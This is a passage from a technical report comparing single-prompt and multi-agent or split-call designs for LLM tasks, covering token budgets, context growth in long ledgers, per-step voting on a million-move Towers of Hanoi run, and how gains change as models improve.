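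The budgets may not have been as equal as the study's design suggests. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every system, but also about three times as many successes per token for a single agent as for the centralised design. Since the overall success rates were almost identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%, the centralised design must have used about three times as many tokens by that measure. They also didn't include a vote over several attempts, which might have recovered some of the 28-point gain in financial analysis.

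Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits the crafting and software tasks, but not the office tasks, where discussion between agents helped slightly even though a single agent succeeded 63% of the time. The estimate also depends on a coefficient that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the interaction behind the threshold was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Whether the parts of a task are independent looks like a better guide to when adding agents helps than any particular success rate.

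### Starting afresh during a long task

A single agent can do worse than a split system when a task keeps adding text to its prompt. Anchan and Sen (2026) tested this in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* by giving gpt-oss-20b ledgers of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. One system processed the whole ledger in a single conversation, one transaction per call. The other started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note containing the balance, any money on hold and the amounts of recent transactions. The note needed those amounts because some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number.

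Both systems had the same token limit for each transaction. Each tested the same 100 ledgers at each length.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one conversation | Final balance right, fresh starts | Tokens written, one conversation | Tokens written, fresh starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The comparison is fairest at 100 transactions, where both systems wrote about the same number of tokens. At 20 transactions, the notes doubled the token count, so some of the advantage could come from extra computation.

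Splitting also reduced the input tenfold at 100 transactions, from about 2 million tokens to 0.2 million. If the initial prompt has a tokens and each of n steps adds d more, a continuous conversation reads

a × n + d × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens in total. With a at 197 and d at 398, 100 steps come to 2.03 million. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, while regular fresh starts keep the growth roughly linear. If cached text cost a tenth as much, the gap in cost would shrink to about fourfold, because most of the long conversation is repeated text.

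In the single conversation, the failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Anchan and Sen use this kind of curve to estimate when fresh starts pay off. Suppose each additional token of context raises the chance of failure at a step by λ, a note has s tokens, and each handoff adds a chance of failure h. If every step gets its own call and these chances are small, splitting helps when the number of steps is greater than about

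2(h + λs) ÷ (λd)

In their worked example, λ is 0.000005, d is 400, s is 300 and h is 0.02. The result is 21.5, so splitting helps from the 22nd step. Doubling the loss per handoff raises the result to 41.5. If longer context does no harm, λ is zero and splitting never helps. For the actual ledgers with five transactions per conversation, their fuller calculation put the crossover at 10 transactions, but they tested no ledger with fewer than 20.

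Dividing a prompt carefully can also help at nearly equal cost when the input is long from the start. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) includes a task with investors' transactions scattered through long tables of prices. According to Anchan and Sen's account of the results, GPT-5 scored 57.0 when a vote among repeated attempts decided its answer. A system designed by experts, which extracted and calculated each investor's results separately and used an ordinary program to coordinate the calls, scored 96.5 and cost 16% more.

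Systems that designed their own workflows gained at most 6.6 points on this task and cost roughly two to five times as much. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* found that such workflows often amounted to repeated attempts and a vote on the answer. The expert design succeeded because it split the work by investor, and one investor's transactions don't affect another's.

### Voting on every step

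Separate steps also let a developer correct errors before they affect later steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

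Each call received the current arrangement, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement. The system repeated each step until one response led every other response by k votes, then passed that response to the next step.

Suppose one attempt is right with probability p, and all the mistakes take the form of the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for a vote. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. It follows that

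P(step correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of completing all n steps is this probability raised to the power n. For the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Accuracy of one attempt | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | Almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

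The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three and accuracy near 99.9%, each step needs about three attempts on average, so the whole puzzle takes a little over 3 million calls. GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, made every move correctly with this method.

Voting on whole solutions would not work at this length, because a model that is 99% accurate on each move gets all 1,000 moves right only about once in 23,000 attempts. Under the same assumptions, Meyerson and colleagues calculate that putting m moves in each call multiplies the expected cost by about 1 ÷ pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% accuracy, ten moves per call would raise the cost by about 9%, and a thousand would multiply it by about 23,000.

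The calculation is too optimistic if a model keeps making the same mistake at one step. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding responses that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to contain errors. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result also depends on already knowing how to solve the puzzle. The strategy in the prompt determines the correct move for each arrangement, so the model never has to plan or decide which sub-task comes next. All correct responses are identical, so the votes are easy to count. The arrangement of the disks also contains everything the next call needs. Anchan and Sen calculate that with a million steps, the chance of losing information at each handoff has to be around one in a million or less, however good the voting is.

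Few ordinary tasks have all of these features. A developer could have the model vote on whether one interview says that the bridge closure stopped the bus, since the answer is yes or no. But repeated votes on the nurse's report alone won't reveal the bridge closure, and nobody can list in advance every step needed to find all the relationships. Meyerson and colleagues report promising results on long multiplication from early tests in which the model also proposes ways to divide a problem and votes on them.

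### What happens as models improve

Splitting can help less when a stronger model handles the whole task better. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of engineering systems. Using several agents that checked and revised one another's work raised the share of descriptions with valid syntax from 50% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% for Qwen3-max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already reached 100% with one agent. Each figure comes from only ten runs. The improvement came from checking and revising, which a single agent could also do with more calls.

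But a model can also be too weak to benefit. On the investor task, the expert's division added 0.5 points for GPT-4o, 10.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 39.5 for GPT-5. GPT-4o started at 22.1, so it had plenty of room to improve, but presumably still made too many mistakes on each investor.

The benefit of splitting may therefore rise and then fall as models improve. It is greatest when a model does the parts almost perfectly but still fails on the whole. With further progress, models should eventually succeed on the whole of a fixed task too, though people may then give them longer tasks. Tran and Kiela tested successive Gemini models without a limit on thinking tokens. Both the single call and the sequential steps improved from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, but the single call usually stayed slightly ahead, so better models didn't make sequential steps worthwhile on those questions.

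The newest models in the equal-budget comparisons that covered several task types were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Some experiments described earlier used more recent models, such as the rubric test with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, where separate calls cost more and rarely improved accuracy. None of the equal-budget tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of any remaining gain from splitting prompts for those models is unknown.

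The evidence has a larger gap for extraction, because none of the experiments described earlier compared a split with repeated single prompts at equal computation and scored both against an answer key. For the interviews, two attempts at the single prompt would use about 102,000 input tokens, compared with 63,000 for one call per report. If the two attempts missed relationships independently, combining their lists would raise recall from 60% to 84%, above the 68% calculated earlier for separate calls. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same relationships each time. The combined list would also contain the false entries from both attempts.
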